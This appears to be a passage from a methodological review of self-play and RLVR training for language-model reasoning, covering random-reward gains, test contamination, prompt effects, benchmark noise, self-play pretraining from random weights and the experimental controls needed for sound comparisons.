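Chae and colleagues ran the pass@k test on two Absolute Zero models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They found the same crossover, with the self-play models ahead at small k and the starting models ahead at large k, but the drop at large k was not statistically significant. They take this as a sign that self-play preserves the starting model's range better than ordinary RLVR, perhaps because its problems are more varied. However, a nonsignificant drop in only two models is weak evidence that self-play is better than another method in this respect.

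They also argue that Absolute Zero can never go beyond its starting model. The model learns only from answers it produces itself, so it can never be rewarded for an answer to which it gives zero probability. This is true but matters little in practice, because language models give almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero.

A second version of the argument covers answers that are merely very unlikely. It says their combined probability can grow by at most a constant factor in each training step. If that factor were 1.1, the limit after 100 steps would be almost 14,000 times the starting probability. The argument also treats training as shifting probability among separate answers, but a real update changes weights that the model uses for every problem, so practice on an easy problem can make the solution to a hard one more likely.

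A large gain in accuracy can require few changes to what a model writes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by RLVR on 120 AIME problems. Training raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4 per cent.

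With 256 attempts, the untrained model with a few borrowed tokens solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. Much of the necessary skill was therefore already in the untrained model, although the borrowed tokens nearly doubled the average length of its solutions.

### Gains from random rewards

A rise in test scores does not show that the model learned from correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute that began with experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 2025. Training with random rewards raised this model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

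Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally, so their effects should cancel out on average. There are three competing explanations for why they did not.

The clipping rule in the update is one reason random updates can strengthen what the model already tends to do. If the rule limits changes to 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 or fall to 0.08. A token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its upper limit, but it can fall only to 0.72. For Qwen2.5-Math, the strengthened tendencies include reasoning in the style of computer code, which often helps it.

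Another explanation is contamination: the model saw the test problems before the experiment. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random or wrong rewards leads Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

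The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more. The work that *Checking the Checkers* cites for this view finds that clipping has too small an effect to act as a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

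More recent results suggest that this is not unique to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. When each string came with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

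The OLMo-2 model gained up to 48 points without any real problems or meaningful rewards in this training. The instruction seems to have brought out ability it already had. A self-play experiment on a base model could produce a similar gain, whatever the quality of its proposer and checker. Researchers can test for this by repeating the run with random rewards and measuring how much of the gain remains.

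### Starting scores that are too low

A badly chosen prompt can make the starting model look worse than it is. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of problems but puts only half of its correct answers in the box that the grading program reads, so it scores 20 per cent. Training that only teaches it to use the box every time will double the score without improving its mathematics.

When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the starting model's score rose on every benchmark. The trained models' scores also rose, especially on MinervaMath. The researchers attribute part of the gain from short runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to following instructions and presenting answers properly.

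The first word of a response can affect a model's accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model always began with "Alright", while the untrained model began in many different ways. Forcing the untrained model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, an increase equal to about 35 per cent of the gain from training. Someone who compared the models using only the original prompt would have attributed those 3.2 points to learning.

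Base models are the most exposed to this problem, and they also gained the most in SPIRAL. For a fairer comparison, researchers can use separate problems to choose the best prompt for the starting model, accept correct answers in any clear format, and train another copy of that model with rewards for format alone.

### Noise on small tests

Many benchmarks have too few problems to detect a small gain. If a model makes one attempt at each of n problems and its score is s, the standard error is:

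standard error = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

If a model solves six of 30 problems, its score is 20 per cent and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) = 0.073, or about 7 percentage points. Solving one more problem would raise the score by 3.3 points. With 500 problems and the same score, the standard error falls to 1.8 points.

Making more attempts at each problem reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which problems are in the test. On a 30-problem test, if the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score falls from 7.3 percentage points with one attempt per problem to 1.8 with 16. If instead it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other 24, it will score 20 per cent every time, but another set of 30 problems could easily contain four or eight that it can solve.

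Comparing two models on the same problems removes much of this second kind of luck. Suppose the score rises from 6 to 9 out of 30, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points. On the same test, the standard error is about 5.5 points if the new model solves everything the old one did and three more problems. If it solves six new problems but loses three old ones, the standard error is almost 10 points. Researchers therefore need to report which problems were gained and lost, not just the two averages.

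Zhang and colleagues used both remedies, with 16 attempts at each of 120 problems and paired comparisons. They estimated that the trained model's later token choices added 5.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6) beyond the effect of "Alright". They had used separate problems to choose which version of the trained model to test. Choosing the version that scores best on the final benchmark would favour lucky results.

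Neither remedy accounts for variation between training runs. CompassPlay's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across repeated runs. If two methods both vary this much, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 4.1 points. Averaging three runs of each reduces it to 2.4. More attempts with the same trained models would not reduce the variation between runs. They would not correct for contamination either, since a model that has memorised an answer will give it consistently.

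### Starting from random weights

Starting with models that know nothing avoids many of these problems. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained two small networks from random weights, a generator and a learner. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation.
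2. A computer runs them, and each produces a sequence of bytes.
3. The learner practises predicting the next byte.
4. The generator earns reward for sequences that suit the learner's current stage, and both networks are updated.

The researchers first considered rewarding sequences that are hard to predict, but a generator could earn that reward by adding random bytes. Their final reward, which is related to CompassPlay's, measures how strongly the learner's gradient on a new sequence aligns with the change in the learner's weights over the second half of training so far. Sequences that the learner has mastered produce almost no gradient, and random bytes produce gradients in unrelated directions, so both score low. But the reward ignores the sign of the alignment, so a sequence that would push the weights in the opposite direction also scores well.

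Cowsik and colleagues measured transfer by testing how well the learner predicts text, images, speech, music, DNA and code without further training. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte. A learner that treats all 256 values as equally likely needs 8. Neither network trains on natural data, so neither can have memorised the test, and the answer format does not affect the loss.

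The loss fell predictably as computation increased, following this curve:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, E is the limit that the loss approaches, and A and α are fitted to the results. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25 per cent of the remaining distance to the limit. Published values for ordinary training on text are 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to about 10 to 20 per cent. However, self-play has a higher limit because it cannot teach the learner facts about the world, such as the name of a city. The larger α therefore does not make self-play the better way to learn text.

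The loss fell much faster with the adaptive generator than when programs in the same language came from a fixed random distribution. A hand-designed source of sequences with grammar-like structure did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

Cowsik and colleagues also trained new learners on programs from successively later stages of the generator, using the same number of tokens each time. Learners trained on later programs were better at predicting text, audio and images. Because each learner started from scratch, this comparison measures the quality of the generator's data separately from the skill of the original learner.

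The researchers made limited use of natural data, choosing settings such as the learning rate by the loss on text and DNA. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and predicting bytes is very different from solving mathematics problems. Starting ordinary training from the self-play networks reduced the data needed by about 28 per cent for images and 35 per cent for audio. Those figures don't count the self-play, and the advantage shrank considerably by the end of training.

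### Measuring how much there is to learn

Another approach is to measure whether the proposer's tasks contain anything new for a model to learn. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train an observer model on the tasks and record its loss on each token when the token first appears. They then subtract the fully trained observer's loss on the same token and add up the differences.

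For example, the observer's loss on four tokens might be 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits at first, and 2 bits on each after training. The differences are 6, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 10 bits of learnable information. Random tokens might have a loss of 8 bits each both before and after training, which gives zero. A trivial pattern that the observer could predict from the start would also give zero. To avoid counting memorised noise, the method uses the stage of training that best balances what the observer has learned against its loss on new data.

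The researchers applied the measure to Absolute Zero's Python tasks. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks had much more of it than deduction or abduction tasks. As self-play continued, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising. The researchers think this is why self-play levels off. They argue that the proposer, solver and checker must improve together, and that this requires more model capacity and new outside information.

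The experiment is consistent with this argument but does not prove it, because it did not raise the amount of learnable information and test whether the solver then kept improving. The amount measured also depends on the observer. It first rose and then fell as the observer became larger, so comparisons between rounds need the same observer. Cowsik and colleagues used a similar measure and found a steady rise as their generator trained, which suggests that the fluctuations do not occur in all self-play.

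Liu, Qi and colleagues also caution that the measure is new, has not been widely validated and cannot replace tests of accuracy. Data can contain a lot of structure that is useless for the task. For example, a proposer that invented a new secret code each week would give the observer plenty to learn but not make it better at mathematics.

### Controls for a sound comparison

To show that self-play caused a gain, a study has to compare it with simpler explanations:

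| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Another method with equal compute | More computation would have helped anyway |
| Frozen proposer | The proposer did not need to learn |
| Fixed set of human-written problems | Existing problems would have worked as well |
| Random or format-only rewards | Correct feedback was unnecessary |
| Several model families | The gain depends on one family's earlier training |
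| Several runs of each method | The difference is chance |

A comparison at equal compute should count every output the model generates, not just training steps. For each new task in Absolute Zero, the model writes one proposal, makes eight attempts to estimate the pass rate, and then makes at least one more attempt for training. Matching only the number of solver updates would ignore most of this work. The other method should be allowed to use the same compute on more problems or more attempts.

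The frozen proposer should have the same starting weights, documents and filters as the one that learns. Otherwise, the comparison also tests those differences. Neither SPICE nor Absolute Zero fully meets this standard. SPICE's fixed proposer was larger, and Absolute Zero's proposer, though not trained as a proposer, still changed along with the solver.

The human-written problems should cover the same subject and have a suitable range of difficulty, or self-play may do better only because the fixed set was too easy. The comparison with human-written issues in self-play on software bugs nearly met this standard. Tests of general reasoning should include at least some problems newer than the model, and a pass@k curve can show whether the model gained accuracy but lost the ability to solve some problems it used to solve.

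Most of the reasoning experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI has reported self-play on a much larger scale with GPT-Red, but its tests measured attacks and resistance to prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about whether self-play improves reasoning in the largest models.
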